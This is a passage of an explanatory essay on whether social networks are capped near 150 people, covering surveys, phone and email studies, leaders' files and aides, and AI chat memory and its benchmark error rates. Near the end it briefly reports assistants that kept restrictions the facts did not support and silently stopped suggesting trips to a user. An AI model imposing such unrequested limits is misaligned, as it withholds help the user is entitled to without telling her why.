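Dunbar (2016) concluded in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size* that online networks are about as large as offline ones, and that social media have not removed the limit. This is despite the fact that one post can reach hundreds of people, which might be expected to raise any limit that comes from lack of time. The study used two British surveys from 2015, one of 2,000 regular social media users and one of 1,375 professionals, whether or not they used social media. The average number of Facebook friends was 155.2 in the first survey and 182.8 in the second.

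The friend counts are weak evidence for this. Adding someone on Facebook takes a click, and people stay on the list even if the user is never in touch with them again. The regular users considered only 27.6 per cent of their Facebook friends genuine, which would be about 43 people on an average list of 155. That average is close to Dunbar's number but measures something different. Facebook lists and offline networks also vary differently with age. Respondents aged 18 to 24 had 282 Facebook friends on average, more than older people did, whereas Dunbar notes that young people tend to have smaller offline networks.

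Regular social media users in the survey said they had, on average, 4.1 people they would turn to in a crisis and 13.6 close friends, similar to the figures from before social media. These averages hardly varied with age, even though younger respondents had much longer friend lists. This suggests that social media have added little to the two innermost layers. The survey doesn't show whether they help people keep up more of the outer 100 relationships, for which a message or two a year may be enough.

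Lockdowns provided something closer to an experiment, because they suddenly cut off in-person socialising. Cekini and colleagues followed 1,286 Twitter users for seven years and counted a tie as active if the user replied to, mentioned or retweeted someone at least once a year. Active networks grew sharply in the year after March 2020, mostly in the outer circles, and shrank again the following year. The researchers think users moved effort online while they couldn't meet people, then moved it back. That fits the idea that people have a fixed amount of effort for relationships, but the study didn't record offline contact, so it can't show that users' total networks stayed the same size. Retweeting someone once a year is also a much weaker sign of a relationship than exchanging phone calls.

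Dunbar told Live Science that technology "hasn't changed anything". Samuel Roberts, a psychologist, told the same outlet that it is an open question whether messaging and social media change the constraints by making it easier to stay in touch. Roberts's position fits the evidence better, at least for the outer layers.

### The average of 154

Dunbar supports his prediction with an average of 154, which he gets by giving equal weight to 11 figures in a 2020 table. They range from about 72, for a sample of women, to 250, for email. The table includes the Christmas-card lists, the phone customers with at least 100 contacts and the British Facebook friends, along with American wedding guest lists and scientists' co-authors. These measure different things, and some are limited by other factors, such as the cost of a wedding. The table omits the estimates of about 290. That is defensible if those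 estimates count mere acquaintances, but Facebook friends and co-authors may be no closer than acquaintances.

150 is therefore a reasonable rough average for the number of people someone is in contact with about once a year, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a universal limit. There is better evidence that personal networks are finite and very uneven. Even the scale-up surveys, which count people the respondent barely knows, give averages in the hundreds, and a handful of relationships take up a large share of a person's effort.

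## Is the limit set by memory, time or attention?

People might keep up only a limited number of relationships because they can't remember enough about everyone, don't have time to stay in touch, or find it hard mental work to understand other people. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to get past the limit, because a diary, for example, can make up for a bad memory but not for a lack of time.

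### Remembering people and how they are connected

Memory for individuals is the easiest cause to rule out, since people recognise about 5,000 faces and can name about 1,500 of them. But to keep up a relationship, you also need to know your history with the person, and often who else they are close to or have fallen out with. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* distinguishes relationships based on direct dealings from those an individual infers by watching others, and describes managing both kinds as mentally demanding.

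The number of relationships between other people grows much faster than the number of people. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That gives 11,175 pairs for 150 people and 49,995,000 for 10,000 people. A network 67 times as large has about 4,500 times as many pairs.

In practice, people don't have to remember how every pair of their contacts gets on. If they did, their memory would fail long before they ran out of room for names. Most of a city dweller's contacts have never met one another, so there is little to remember about those pairs. People can also work out many relationships from a few facts, such as which contacts work together or are related. The number of pairs is therefore an upper bound on what people have to remember, and the true amount comes close to it only in a village or a monkey troop, where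 everyone deals with everyone else.

### Understanding what other people think

Understanding other people, or mentalising, takes more than remembering facts about them. Suppose you are planning a dinner and wonder whether Anna will mind that Ben has invited Carla. You have to judge what Anna will think Ben meant by it, and the answer may change by next month. Each guest adds another point of view to keep in mind.

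According to *Neurobiological Bases of Social Networks*, researchers have proposed that mentalising ability limits people's networks. Much of the evidence comes from brain scans like those of Powell and colleagues, who linked network size to mentalising and to the volume of the orbital prefrontal cortex. *Social brain volume is associated with in-degree social network size* measured older adults' networks by how many other people named them as a contact, so participants couldn't inflate the figure by overestimating their own popularity. Those named by more people tended to have more volume in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in mentalising. A second mentalising region showed the link only under a looser statistical threshold.

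These correlations may apply more to close relationships than to all 150. *Neuroimaging Studies Reveal the Subtle Difference Among Social Network Size Measurements*, a review, found that the orbitofrontal cortex, essentially the region that Powell and colleagues measured, was most clearly linked to the innermost layer of a network. This makes sense, because living with someone requires a detailed, current understanding of their state of mind, while exchanging yearly messages with a cousin requires much less. Mentalising could plausibly limit how many close friends a person can have, but it is less obvious why it would limit distant ones to 100.

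### Hours in the year

The 550 contacts a year that Dunbar's layers require at a minimum fall very unevenly across the network:

| People | Contacts a year with each | Total contacts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 closest | 52 | 260 |
| next 10 | 12 | 120 |
| next 35 | 2 | 70 |
| last 100 | 1 | 100 |
| **150** | | **550** |

Nearly half of these contacts go to five people. The outermost 100 people, two-thirds of the network, need less than a fifth of them.

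Whether people have time for a much larger network depends on how close the relationships are. Monthly contact with 3,000 people would take 36,000 contacts a year, or about 99 a day. At ten minutes each, that is more than 16 hours a day. Yearly contact would take only about eight contacts a day, or less than an hour and a half. A determined person could manage that, so the minimum contact rate can't explain why the outermost layer stays at about 100 people.

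Making friends takes far longer than staying in touch with them. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, estimated that two people need to spend 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. Hours spent working together counted for less. As the University of Kansas reports in *How to make friends?* (2018), he based these estimates on surveys of two groups. He asked 355 adults who had moved home in the previous six months about one person each had met since. He also asked 112 first-year students, two weeks after they started university, about two people they had met there, and followed up four and seven weeks later.

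If these hours are running totals, a person with 15 good friends, 35 friends and 100 casual friends would have spent about 11,000 hours making them, or 15 years at two hours a day. Making 3,000 casual friends at 50 hours each would take 150,000 hours, or about 26 years at 16 hours a day.

These sums are rough. Hall's thresholds mark where a closer friendship becomes more likely, so some friendships form sooner. Wellman's summary of the research, *331 Time & Close Friendship*, reports that the chance of being casual friends rather than acquaintances doubled at about 43 hours together in the first three weeks. Some of the hours are also a result of friendship, since people seek out those they already like. Hall found that people double or triple their time together within three weeks as they move from one stage to the next. And an evening with six friends counts towards six friendships at once,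 so the total time needed is less than the sum of the hours for each friendship. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could make thousands of friends this way.

### What happens when new people arrive

If people have a fixed amount of time or attention for relationships, a new friend should leave less for the others. Miritello, Moro and colleagues (2013), in *Time as a limited resource*, looked for this effect in 9 billion calls among 20 million customers of a European phone company over 11 months. People with more contacts spent more time on the phone, but total talking time levelled off at about 300 contacts. Average time per contact was highest for people with around 20 contacts, and people with large networks had weaker ties on average.

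This fits a time limit, but most customers spent only seconds or minutes a day on calls, while a small minority talked for more than an hour. Few of them can have stopped because calls had filled their day. Other activities may have left them little time for calls, or they may have wanted to keep their phone bills down or had nothing more to say.

In *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013) used 19 months of call records from about 20 million people to find ties that began or ended during a seven-month window. To avoid mistaking a long silence for an ending, they checked for calls in the six months before and after the window. The average person gained about eight ties and lost about eight, so the number active at any moment hardly changed. About three-quarters of the ties active at the start lasted the whole seven months.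 Some people kept about 90 per cent of their ties and others replaced nearly half, but the totals tended to stay steady in both groups.

A steady total doesn't prove that new ties push out old ones. Someone who meets a few people a year through work, and loses touch with about as many who move away, would also have a stable network, even if they were far from any limit. A better test is to watch people who suddenly meet many new people.

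In *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012) tracked the outgoing calls of 24 British students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. The researchers gave them phones with 500 free minutes a month and unlimited texts. For each half-year, they ranked every student's contacts by number of calls and calculated the share of calls that went to each rank. They called this pattern the student's *social signature*. On average, women made 25 per cent of their calls to their top contact and 48 per cent to their top three, compared with 20 and 40 per cent for men.

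The people in these networks changed a great deal. Of everyone a student called in the first or second half-year, only 22 per cent on average received calls in both. Among each student's five most-called contacts in the second half-year, 29 per cent were new. Yet the signatures kept their shape. When the researchers compared each student's signature with the other students', 82 per cent of the differences were larger than the change in that student's own signature between half-years. New friends took the places of old ones, who then got fewer calls or none.

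This result is partly arithmetic, because shares of calls have to add up to 100 per cent. If a newcomer takes a tenth of the calls, the others' combined share must fall by a tenth. The students could in principle have made room by calling more or by spreading their calls more evenly. Their stable signatures show that they didn't spread them more evenly, but the study can't show whether they were unable to or didn't want to. Saramäki and colleagues mention personality as a possible explanation, since some people may prefer a few intense friendships.

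*Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) found similarly stable signatures in two datasets, for calls, texts and both combined. A text takes seconds to write, so if time were the only limit, people should find it easier to spread texts across many contacts than calls. The signatures for the two look similar, which is some evidence that attention or preference also matters.

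### How a fixed budget could produce layers

In *Cognitive resource allocation determines the organization of personal networks*, Tamarit, Cuesta and colleagues (2018) offered a mathematical explanation of why networks have a few close ties and many distant ones. Their model treats time and mental effort as a single budget. It works as follows:

1. A person has a certain number of relationships and a fixed budget of effort to spend on them.
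2. Relationships fall into categories with different costs. A close friend costs more than an acquaintance.
3. Many ways of dividing the relationships among the categories would use up the budget exactly. The model picks the division that assumes nothing beyond the two totals. The reasoning is like that for 100 coin tosses, where about 50 heads is the likeliest result because more sequences of tosses produce it than any other.
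4. If the cost falls by the same amount from each category to the next, the number of people changes by the same factor at each step. The factor is e^μ, where μ depends on the budget available per relationship.

Suppose each relationship takes up 4, 3, 2 or 1 units, depending on its layer. Dunbar's layers contain 5, 10, 35 and 100 people when each person is counted once, so together they take up 20 + 30 + 70 + 100 = 220 units. The table shows how the model divides the same 220 units among different numbers of contacts.

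| Contacts | Units per contact | People in each category, closest first |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 220 |
| 150 | 1.47 | about 4, 12, 34, 100 |
| 88 | 2.5 | 22, 22, 22, 22 |
| 55 | 4 | 55, 0, 0, 0 |

With 150 contacts, each category of relationship is about 2.9 times the size of the next closer one, which is near the threefold growth Dunbar describes. With fewer than 88 contacts, the pattern reverses and close ties outnumber distant ones, because the person can be close to most of the people available.

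The model therefore explains layers without assuming that the brain has separate compartments for 5, 15 and 50 people. It doesn't need distinct layers either. Tamarit and colleagues describe a version in which closeness varies continuously, and *Beyond Dunbar circles* develops that idea. This helps explain why clustering algorithms put the boundaries between layers in different places. But the model can't explain the number 150, because the size of the network is one of its inputs. In the worked example, the budget of 220 also came from Dunbar's figures.

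The model's most distinctive prediction is the upside-down network, which has more close ties than distant ones. Tamarit and colleagues first tested the model on 84 students at a university in the Middle East, who rated how close they were to each of the others. About 98 per cent had more distant ties than close ones, as expected. The researchers then used data from four immigrant communities in Catalonia, whose members probably had fewer chances to make friends outside their own group. Each participant had named 30 people and rated how close they were to each. Networks were upside down for 96 per cent of Bulgarians in a small town, 88 per cent of Sikhs, 86 per cent of Chinese immigrants and 68 per cent of Filipinos.

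The difference is striking, but the two groups answered different questions. People who have to name 30 contacts will tend to name those they are closest to first, and may never get to the distant ones. Tamarit and colleagues reply that listing only part of an ordinary network wouldn't reverse its pattern of fewer close contacts than distant ones. In the example above, the closest 30 people would fall into groups of 5, 10 and 15, which still grow with distance. That answers the objection only if participants were strict about whom they called "very close", and someone who describes 15 of their 30 contacts that way may just be using the term loosely. The Bulgarian result is the most convincing, because that community had only about 80 members. The other three had thousands, so it is less clear that their members were short of people to befriend.

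In this model, if a tool reduces the resources some relationships require but doesn't increase the total a person has, people can have more relationships, but Tamarit and colleagues expect them to be weaker on average. Having more relationships of the same strength would require more total resources, or a tool that reduced what every kind of relationship requires.

### Favourite contacts, online and in person

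People usually have to travel to meet someone, but not to send a message. If the need to travel shaped how people divide their attention, online and face-to-face networks should look different. In *Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks*, Adel, Bhuria and colleagues (2026) compared 12 online datasets with 16 offline ones. The online data included texts, emails and Facebook posts. Most of the offline data came from wearable sensors that recorded who was near whom in places such as schools, hospitals and offices.

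Adel and colleagues asked how the chance of contacting someone next depends on how often you have contacted them before. In a simple rich-get-richer process, the chance rises in proportion, so a friend you have messaged 400 times is four times as likely to get the next message as one you have messaged 100 times. In the data, the chance rose at first and then levelled off. They modelled this by capping the number of past contacts that raise the chance. If the cap is 100, the friend with 400 messages is no more likely to hear from you next than the friend with 100, and other people begin to catch up.

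The researchers call the ceiling a person's "bandwidth", but their model holds the number of relationships fixed, so the ceiling isn't a limit on that number. A plateau can also occur without someone running out of capacity. You may have no reason to message your best friend more than you already do, and the researchers themselves suggest that interest in a new person fades after an intense beginning. They also wrote the study at a 72-hour workshop, and their main test of fit used a simpler model without the ceiling, which adequately described about 69 per cent of the face-to-face networks and 52 per cent of the online ones.

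Online and face-to-face networks had similar patterns of favouritism, while data that recorded only who was in the same place showed a different pattern. People seem to concentrate on favourites whenever they choose whom to talk to, whether or not they have to travel. This is evidence against travel as the main reason networks are uneven. But conversation takes time and attention both online and in person, so the result can't separate the effect of time from that of attention.

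### Trust as a way of saving attention

Memory and attention can partly stand in for each other. Burgess and Dunbar (2025), in *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, define trust as the work a person saves by not checking whether others have done what they promised. You can check less often on someone with a long record of reliability, which frees attention for other people, while someone you distrust needs constant watching. On this account, how many people you can deal with depends on how much you trust them as well as on your own abilities.

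The model also covers two ways of holding a group together. If each of 150 members checks on every other, they have 150 × 149, or 22,350, checks to make. If they all deal only with a leader or a shared task, the number is roughly 150. Burgess and Dunbar say the second arrangement better fits their data on about 200,000 Wikipedia users, who gathered to edit a page, argued over changes and eventually left. The researchers say mistrust kept editors coming back, since an editor who trusted the others would not have needed to check their changes.

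Wikipedia disputes are unusual evidence about friendship, and the model's agreement with Dunbar's layers is weaker than it appears. The model calculates each layer by subtracting one from the previous layer and multiplying the result by four times an "efficiency" factor. Starting from 5, an efficiency of 0.875 gives layers of 14, 45.5 and about 156. But the efficiency for Wikipedia's human users was 0.93, which gives about 15, 52 and 188. Burgess and Dunbar chose the lower value because it reproduces the usual layers, so the 156 doesn't independently confirm Dunbar's number. The idea that trust saves attention doesn't depend on this calculation.

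### What a notebook, a telephone or a computer could relieve

Time and attention are hard to tell apart because an hour of conversation uses both. Saramäki and colleagues add that the time people put into a relationship may determine how close it becomes. In the 19-month phone records, Miritello and colleagues found that people tended to have fewer active ties as they got older, up to the age of 70. Retirement usually frees up time, so if time were the only limit, people in their sixties should have more ties. But people also lose colleagues when they retire, and older people may prefer to see friends in person rather than call them, so the decline is only weak evidence that something besides time is involved.

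Motivation may also set the limit. Li and colleagues list it with time, memory and cognitive ability as a constraint on social life. Researchers can see from call records whom people contact, but not whether they lack the capacity for another friend or are content with the friends they have. People in these two situations would respond very differently to a tool that made friendship easier.

A notebook reduces how much people have to remember. At 50 lines to a page, a one-line note on every pair among 150 people would fill about 224 pages, which is tedious but possible. Notes on every pair among 10,000 people would fill about a million pages, so they would have to be kept on a computer. At 100 bytes a pair, they would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But if people already remember far more faces and names than they have relationships, better records should help mostly with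 details, such as a birthday or the name of a contact's new partner.

Phone calls save travel time but not talking time, and the students with free calls still concentrated their calls on a few people. Messages also reduce the time spent talking, and a computer can send greetings on a schedule. That could help most in the outermost layer, where one or two contacts a year may be enough. But none of these tools replaces the effort of understanding what someone is going through, and a birthday message that a friend knows is automatic may not do much to maintain the friendship.

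The other person's time is even harder to save. Hall points out that a potential friend has to want the friendship too, and they have to put in the same hours. If 3,000 people each took 50 hours to become casual friends with one person, they would spend 150,000 hours in total, whatever tools that person used.

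## How do leaders and organisations get past one person's limit?

Leaders who deal with thousands of people don't have time to befriend them all, so they keep notes on people, send aides in their place, put subordinates in charge of groups or speak to everyone at once. Some of these methods reduce what the leader has to remember and others save time, but none gives the leader thousands of the kind of relationships Dunbar counts.

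### Files on people

James Farley managed Franklin Roosevelt's campaigns for governor of New York and then for president. According to Political Dictionary's *Farley File*, he kept a file on everyone Roosevelt met, with details such as the names of their spouse and children, so that Roosevelt could "remember" them at the next meeting. Candidates in ancient Rome likewise took along a slave who told them the names of the people they met in the street. These reminders work because people mostly remember such details about those they care about, so being remembered feels like evidence of a relationship.

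The banker David Rockefeller had a much larger file. Cooper Hewitt's *The Power of the Rolodex* (2014) quotes him as saying that he had recorded most of the people he had met since the 1940s. Each card listed every meeting with that person, so he could review them before the next one. The Wall Street Journal's *David Rockefeller's Rolodex Was the Stuff of Legend. Here's a First Peek* describes a custom-built machine five feet high, with 200,000 cards covering about 100,000 people, or about four new people a day for 70 years.

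The cards recorded what Rockefeller would otherwise have had to remember about people, but he still needed time to see them. Five minutes a year with each of 100,000 people would have taken him nearly 23 hours a day. Most of them can't have been in his active network, although the cards would have made it easier to revive an old tie. Claims about unaided memory on this scale are harder to believe. American Heritage's *"Big Jim" Farley* repeats the story that Farley could call 50,000 Democrats by their first names, but none of the students Jenkins and colleagues tested knew more than about 10,000 faces.

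A file also lets one person use what another has learned. The National Woman's Party, which campaigned for American women's right to vote, kept an index with 22 cards for each senator, according to the National Park Service. Its lobbyists wrote a report after each conversation. The National Park Service's *Deadly Political Index* says that if a congressman claimed women in his state didn't want the vote, the party would often send someone to his district, and his office would receive a flood of letters from women there. While Maud Younger ran the lobbying, from 1916 on, 22 senators came round to women's suffrage. The party was also picketing the White House in those years, so the change can't be credited to the index alone.

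Politicians now typically keep their files in electronic databases, which any number of staff can search at once. A canvasser can therefore continue a conversation that a colleague began, so the voter's relationship is partly with the campaign and not just with one person in it.

Keeping files on people doesn't meet the obligations that relationships create. The FDR Library's *Democratic Party National Committee Papers* lists 348 feet of documents from 1928 to 1948, including job applications from 1934 to 1936. Approved applications take up part of one box, and the rest of that box and 24 more hold unapproved ones. Some successful applications may have ended up elsewhere, but a party that treats so many people as friends will get more requests than it can grant.

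### One person's email

Email keeps a copy of every exchange, and a message can take less than a minute. If record-keeping and the effort of staying in touch were the main constraints, someone who used email very heavily might have an unusually large network. Di Cursi and colleagues studied such a person through Jmail, an archive of one public figure's email that became public through a legal investigation. It contains 287,630 messages and 4,299 contacts over 36 years. The average was 22 messages a day across the whole archive, and about 64 per active day in its core period, from 2009 to 2018.

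Even so, the active network in a given year was around 150 people, or about 3.5 per cent of all contacts. Work email at Enron had not shown a layer that large. The high volume came from very frequent contact with these people. Those in the innermost layers accounted for close to 2,000 messages a year each, more than five a day, and even those in the outermost layer averaged over 100 each, or about two a week.

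By Dunbar's usual thresholds, many of these people would have counted as close friends or family. To adjust, the researchers took the fifth most frequent contact, who should be at the edge of the support clique. That person's contact rate was 17 times Dunbar's minimum of once a week, so they multiplied every threshold by 17. The layers then looked much more like Dunbar's. The innermost was almost bound to contain about five people, because the researchers had used the fifth contact to set the scale, but this did not fix the sizes of the others. The total of about 150 doesn't depend on the adjustment, since an earlier analysis had found it with the thresholds unadjusted.

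Among people who exchanged emails with the public figure from 2016 to 2018, those who received the most also tended to send the most back, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95.

This suggests that people can use easy communication to keep in closer contact with the same number of people. But the evidence is one person's email, from a selective and partly redacted archive. Di Cursi and colleagues say the archive under-represents occasional contacts, so the complete mailbox could show a larger network. The outer layers also changed more from year to year than the inner ones, so more than 150 people must have belonged to the network at some point in the decade.

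### Sending someone else

Aides can spend time maintaining a leader's relationships, which a file can't do. In *Jim Farley's Story*, Farley (1948) describes how he prepared Roosevelt's bid for the 1932 Democratic nomination. He wrote to every county chairman asking for an honest report on the district, and a suitable letter went out for births, marriages and deaths. Roosevelt saved his friendly, personal calls for people in key positions, many of whom, Farley says, were among his firmest supporters at the convention. But Farley was judging his own methods, and he admits people who took part in the nomination tended to exaggerate their role.

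People who receive mass mailings still look for signs of personal attention. Farley signed his letters in green ink, and he told American Heritage that when one went out in black, the recipient would sometimes write to ask whether he had given up green. Such touches can take a lot of work at scale. As Postmaster General, he signed official commissions in green until he found that the ink faded in sunlight, and then he had to retrace more than 10,000 signatures.

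In the summer of 1931, Farley visited 18 states in 19 days to meet Democratic leaders and find out what they thought of Roosevelt. When Farley got back, he reported every incident in detail to Roosevelt and his adviser Louis Howe. Roosevelt had avoided nearly three weeks of travel, but he still had to spend time learning what had happened.

*Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar*, published in January 2026, uses a mathematical model to quantify this burden. In the model, an autonomous digital character, or avatar, can meet a user's friends in a virtual world while the user is busy. The user then needs a *debriefing* to learn what was said. The researchers consider this essential because a relationship takes thought as well as time. If users never absorb what their avatars have learned, they stop putting any thought into the friendship, and it fades into an acquaintanceship.

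The saving on each hour is small:

1. The avatar is less engaging than the user, so it has to spend longer with the friend. In an earlier experiment, people rated the sense of being with someone at 4.182 out of 5 when they thought of their partner as human and 3.236 when they thought of it as a computer. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.29, so the avatar needs 1.29 hours to replace one hour of the user's company.
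2. Debriefing takes 0.63 hours for each hour the avatar spends with a friend. This figure comes from research on summarising text and on how well chatbots convey social cues.
3. Replacing one hour therefore costs the user 1.29 × 0.63 = 0.81 hours of debriefing, or about 49 minutes. The user gains 11 minutes.
4. The model allows at most 50 minutes of debriefing a day, a limit taken from research on attention in lectures. That comes to 304 hours a year, which is enough to replace about 374 hours of socialising. The user saves the difference of about 70 hours.

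The researchers estimate that each relationship in the outermost layer takes 8.81 hours a year, far more than a yearly greeting would. At that rate, 70 hours would support about eight more relationships. Doubling the layer would take about 1,000 hours. The table shows how the result changes if only debriefing gets shorter.

| Debriefing per hour of avatar time | Avatar time a year | User's time saved | Extra outer-layer ties |
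|---|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes | 392 hours | almost none | 0 |
| 38 minutes (the model's estimate) | 483 hours | 70 hours | 8 |
| 24 minutes | 760 hours | 285 hours | 32 |
| 12 minutes | 1,520 hours | 874 hours | 99 |

So the benefit depends heavily on how much of a conversation the user can safely miss. A two-line summary may be enough for a distant cousin but not for a friend whose marriage is ending.

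The researchers also simulated a year of social life for networks of 68, 126 and 170 people. Friends wanted to meet by certain dates, and the user couldn't see some of them on the same day as others. Using an avatar reduced the penalties for late meetings by about 95 per cent when there were few such conflicts and by about 75 per cent when there were many.

These results all come from simulations, not real friendships. The model assumes that friends will accept the avatar if it stays a little longer. The ratings behind that assumption measured how present a partner seemed, but friends also care whether you made time for them. Someone who discovers that you sent an avatar to dinner might value the friendship less than if you had cancelled.

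### Putting other people in charge

Roosevelt didn't need to keep up a relationship with everyone Farley met, because Farley could do that himself. A leader with such an aide needs a good relationship with the aide, and only enough debriefing to make decisions. A hierarchy repeats this arrangement at every level.

If each person manages 150 others, the leader reaches 150 people directly and 22,500 more through them. A third level would add 3,375,000. But managers also have families and friends, so in practice their subordinates couldn't take up all 150 of their relationships. With 50 subordinates each, the second level would have 2,500 people and the third 125,000, still far more than one person could manage.

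Hierarchies need very few relationships for their size. The two-level hierarchy has 22,651 people, including the leader. If everyone knew everyone else, there would be about 257 million ties, but the hierarchy needs only 22,650, one between each person below the leader and their superior. However, this structure limits the leader's knowledge and control. The leader personally knows fewer than 1 per cent of the members and hears about the rest through intermediaries, any of whom may misunderstand or hide something. If one intermediary leaves, the leader loses the link to the 150 people below.

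Subordinates don't have to be the leader's friends, because rules and bargains can secure much of the cooperation a leader needs. On the night before the 1932 convention, Farley asked his floor leaders to stand up so that the rest of the campaign's team would recognise them, and told everyone to follow their orders. He also met Sam Rayburn, who could speak for the Texas delegation, and offered the vice-presidential nomination to its candidate, John Nance Garner, so he didn't have to win over the delegates one by one. A senator had advised Farley that a ticket with Garner could bring in Texas and California, which had 90 votes between them. Roosevelt was about 104 short on the first ballot.

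Intermediaries can refuse to cooperate or become rivals. In the 1938 primaries, Farley refused to help Roosevelt unseat Democrats who opposed his programme. In 1940 he opposed Roosevelt's bid for a third term and let his own name go before the convention, where he got only 72 votes. He supposedly knew 50,000 Democrats by their first names, so the low count suggests that most of the delegates he had cultivated were more loyal to the president or the party than to him. Farley stayed loyal to the party too, and shortly before the election he telegraphed about 11,000 committee members in New York, urging them to turn out every voter who might support Roosevelt.

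### Speaking to everyone at once

Broadcasting lets a leader address people without intermediaries, as Roosevelt did in his fireside chats on the radio. A talk takes the speaker the same effort whether a thousand people listen or ten million. If ten million people listened for half an hour, they would spend five million hours in total, while the speaker would spend half an hour plus preparation.

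Some listeners come to feel that they know the speaker. This is a parasocial relationship, a bond a person feels with a figure who does not know them. Farley credited the success of the chats to Roosevelt's voice and how sincerely he read. He also remembered that Roosevelt could make people he met feel like old friends, and a speaker with that gift may produce some of the same feeling over the radio.

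A parasocial relationship doesn't require the public figure to remember or attend to any particular person, but it also gives them no knowledge of that person. A broadcaster can ask the whole audience to vote, but can't notice that one listener has just lost a job, or call on another for a favour. Listeners who want a response have to get in touch, and then someone has to deal with them individually. The Democratic Party's papers from the 1940 campaign include three boxes of correspondence that it answered with form letters.

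### The right comparison for an AI

An ambitious politician or company can combine files, aides, a hierarchy and broadcasts, so comparing an AI with one unaided person exaggerates what is new about it. The fair comparison is with an organisation that has a staff. Monthly ten-minute conversations with 3,000 people would fill one person's waking hours, but four employees could hold them if each spent 1,500 hours a year talking. For 100,000 people, the organisation would need about 133 employees, which is fewer than many call centres have.

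An organisation like this can already keep in touch with far more than 150 people, but no one in it has all the relationships. Each employee knows some of the contacts well, colleagues know what is in the notes, and the leader mostly knows summaries. Employees also need pay and supervision, and they can take their contacts with them when they leave. An AI's advantage over such an organisation would have to come from lower costs, or from holding thousands of relationships in one system without depending on the loyalty and memory of thousands of people.

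## Can memory and parallel copies let an AI keep thousands of relationships?

An AI system can already hold separate conversations with many thousands of people and keep notes on each of them, for far less money than a staff would cost. Making the system reliable is harder, because its notes are sometimes wrong or out of date, and what it promises one person can conflict with what it promises another.

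### How a chatbot remembers someone

A language model doesn't learn anything lasting from talking to a user. When a conversation ends, only the text that the surrounding software saves remains. When the user comes back, the software copies some of that text into the context window, next to the recent messages, and the model reads it all before replying.

The software can't simply copy everything. Models read text in tokens, which are word pieces of about four characters each in English. Someone who sends 20 messages a day and gets 20 replies, at about 200 tokens for each pair, produces 4,000 tokens a day. The context window of GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, holds 1.05 million tokens, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The full history would outgrow it in about nine months. Using the full history would become expensive much sooner, because the model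 has to process everything in the window for every reply.

Memory systems therefore save selected facts and look up a few of them when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT has done this. In 2024, it saved a note mainly when a user gave it a clear cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also taken notes on past chats. A version launched in June 2026 revises the notes as time passes, so the note about the trip is changed to the past tense once the trip is over.

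An example of one user over a month shows what such a system has to get right. Suppose Maria mentions on 2 June that her mother will have a hip operation on the 18th.

1. That night, a background process reads the day's conversation and adds a line to Maria's notes: "Mother's hip operation, 18 June."
2. On 9 June, Maria asks for help planning a work trip from the 17th to the 19th. She doesn't mention her mother. The software searches her notes, finds the line about the operation and puts it in the context window. The reply can then point out the clash.
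3. On 15 June, she writes that the hospital has moved the operation to the 25th. The background process has to replace the old date, not just save the new one beside it.
4. On 20 June, she asks for a soup recipe. The search should leave the operation out, because irrelevant notes take up space and can distract the model.
5. On 26 June, she just says hello. By now the notes should show that the operation was due the day before, and a thoughtful reply would ask how it went.

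The search on 9 June is harder than it looks because memory software commonly searches for notes that are close in meaning to the user's message, and a work trip and a hip operation have little in common except their dates.

### How often memory fails

Researchers mostly use two tests of long-term memory, which *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes. LongMemEval asks 500 questions about a user's past conversations, including some where the right response is that the user never said. LoCoMo asks 1,540 questions about dialogues that run to hundreds of turns. A memory system presented in *Eywa* (2026) answered 88.2 per cent of the LongMemEval questions correctly, but the results varied with the kind of question:

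| What the question is about | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one conversation | 70 | 100% |
| A fact that later changed | 78 | 96.2% |
| A preference the user expressed | 30 | 90.0% |
| When things happened | 133 | 87.2% |
| Facts spread over several conversations | 133 | 84.2% |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 73.2% |

The system never missed a simple fact that the user had stated in a single conversation, and it handled changed facts well. It did worst on questions about the assistant's own statements, getting 15 of 56 wrong. That would be a serious weakness in a relationship, because those statements include the assistant's promises.

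Most of the 59 errors happened before the model began to answer. In 27 cases the search failed to find the fact. In 12 the system had never saved it, and in another 12 the search found it but a later step dropped it. Another seven errors were on questions that required the system to combine several notes. In only one case was the model given the evidence and failed to use it. For Maria, the most common failure would be that her notes correctly mention the operation, but the search doesn't find that line when the assistant helps her book the trip.

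ChatGPT's memory improved rapidly from a low starting point in OpenAI's own tests. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that between 2025 and 2026, the score for factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, for following the user's preferences from 55.3 to 71.3, and for staying accurate over time from 52.2 to 75.1. About one answer in four is still wrong when the passage of time matters. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home in California, asks for take-out and gets a list of places open at 5 a.m. in Singapore. Old notes could also contradict one another, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*.

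Small error rates matter more as the number of people grows. If an AI had to recall one fact about each of 10,000 people and failed as often as the system in *Eywa*, it would get about 1,200 facts wrong. A person with 150 friends and the same error rate would make about 18 mistakes. Everyday conversation is probably easier than the test, because every test question requires memory.

The test may be too easy in other ways. *UTILMEM* (2026) argues that most memory benchmarks test recall of single facts and include few convincing distractors, whereas a tutor or companion has to combine scattered hints into useful advice. To advise Maria about a job abroad, an assistant might need to connect the operation with a remark in March about her brother and another in May about money. *MemOps* (2026) treats memory as a series of operations, including updating and forgetting. A system could recall facts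 well and still bring up something the user had asked it to forget.

*OptionWorld* (2026) tests assistants over several days in which information and permissions change. The assistants missed chances to follow up and kept restrictions in memory that the facts did not support, even when they had the key facts. For instance, an assistant might note that Maria can't travel in June when she had only ruled out a few days, and she might never learn why it had stopped suggesting trips.

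### The price of 10,000 conversations

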